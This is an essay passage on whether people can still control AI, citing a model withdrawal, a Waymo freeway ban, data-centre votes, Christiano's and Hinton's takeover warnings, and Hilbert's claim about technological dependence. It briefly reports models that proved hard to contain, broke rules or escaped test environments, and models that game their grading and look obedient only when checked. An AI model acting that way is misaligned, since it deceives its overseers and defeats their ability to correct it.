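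The withdrawal lasted 19 days, which is too short to test Vinge's claim that somebody else will get there first. Taking a model away from customers doesn't delete it or stop its developer from training the next one. The withdrawal worked because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with a copy can keep running the model, and no government can recall every copy.

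Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November, and that the company then paused freeway rides nationwide, which the state had not required. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The state had stopped only the part of the service it thought dangerous, as regulators might with a faulty aircraft.

Voters also restricted data centres. On 3 November, ten US states held 41 local votes on restricting them, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of these votes. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution. People can block the buildings superintelligence would run in without fearing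 it or even thinking about it. But a company that loses a vote in one town can look for another town, and so far the world's AI computing capacity has kept growing quickly.

These cases show that people can still control particular models, cars and building sites, but they don't show whether anyone could stop AI development as a whole. Vinge's argument is strongest on this point, because stopping it would probably take an agreement between several governments, including some that distrust each other. The argument would have much better support if a government had tried to halt the most advanced AI research and failed.

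### The warnings from inside

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that many staff at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies reportedly have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

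A company that holds back a model still controls whether the public gets it. The report is more worrying on the separate question of whether the company controls the model itself. Outsiders can't judge how worrying it is, because "many" could mean dozens of people or hundreds, and the tests aren't public.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) gives the reasoning. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading and could then look obedient whenever somebody is checking. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to control it.

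Both men are talking about something that hasn't happened yet. A high risk of a takeover in the next three years implies that people are still in charge now. The forecasting record also doesn't help us judge whether to believe them. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how much danger they saw in the long term.

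There have also been failures of oversight, in which models broke rules or got out of test environments, or companies failed to monitor what their systems were doing. The cases that outsiders know about can't show that people notice every failure, because a failure that nobody noticed wouldn't be among them.

### Depending on machines

Martin Hilbert, who co-wrote the paper on evolutionary transitions, thinks we have already taken the decisive step. In UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future*, he says that people are "100 percent dependent on technology" and that the merger with it is "just a reality". He challenges anyone who doubts this to switch off their phone for a year, or to try living without any direct or indirect contact with digital payments. They might survive, he says, but would no longer be an integral part of modern society.

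He is right about the dependence, but his test would have given the same result for other technologies long ago. If everyone gave up farming for a year, most people would starve, so by this reasoning we merged with our crops thousands of years before computers existed. The phone test also has one person giving up something that everyone else keeps, and someone who refused to use money or writing would be cut off in much the same way.

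The closest comparison is electricity, which people depend on but still control. A large city that lost it for a year would have no working lifts, few working hospitals and soon no running water, and rich countries have been this dependent for generations. Yet people decide where the power stations go, what they burn and which customers to cut off when supply runs short. People depend on something when losing it would harm them, and they have lost control of it when they can't change what it does. They can also lose control of something they don't depend on, such as the cane toads that have spread across northern Australia and that nobody can get rid of.

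Hilbert's argument still has some force, because people are less willing to shut down a system they depend on. No government would switch off the whole electricity grid to deal with a problem in it, however serious. It would repair or replace the grid piece by piece, over years if necessary, while keeping the power on. If AI became as essential, people could still turn it off but would not be willing to. They would then have to correct AI systems while those systems were running, and Hinton says nobody knows how to do that with a superintelligent one.

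AI doesn't seem to have reached that point. When Anthropic's two best models were unavailable for 19 days in June, its customers could use other companies' models. That was more like losing one power station than losing the grid. Nobody has yet seen how much harm losing all the models at once would do.
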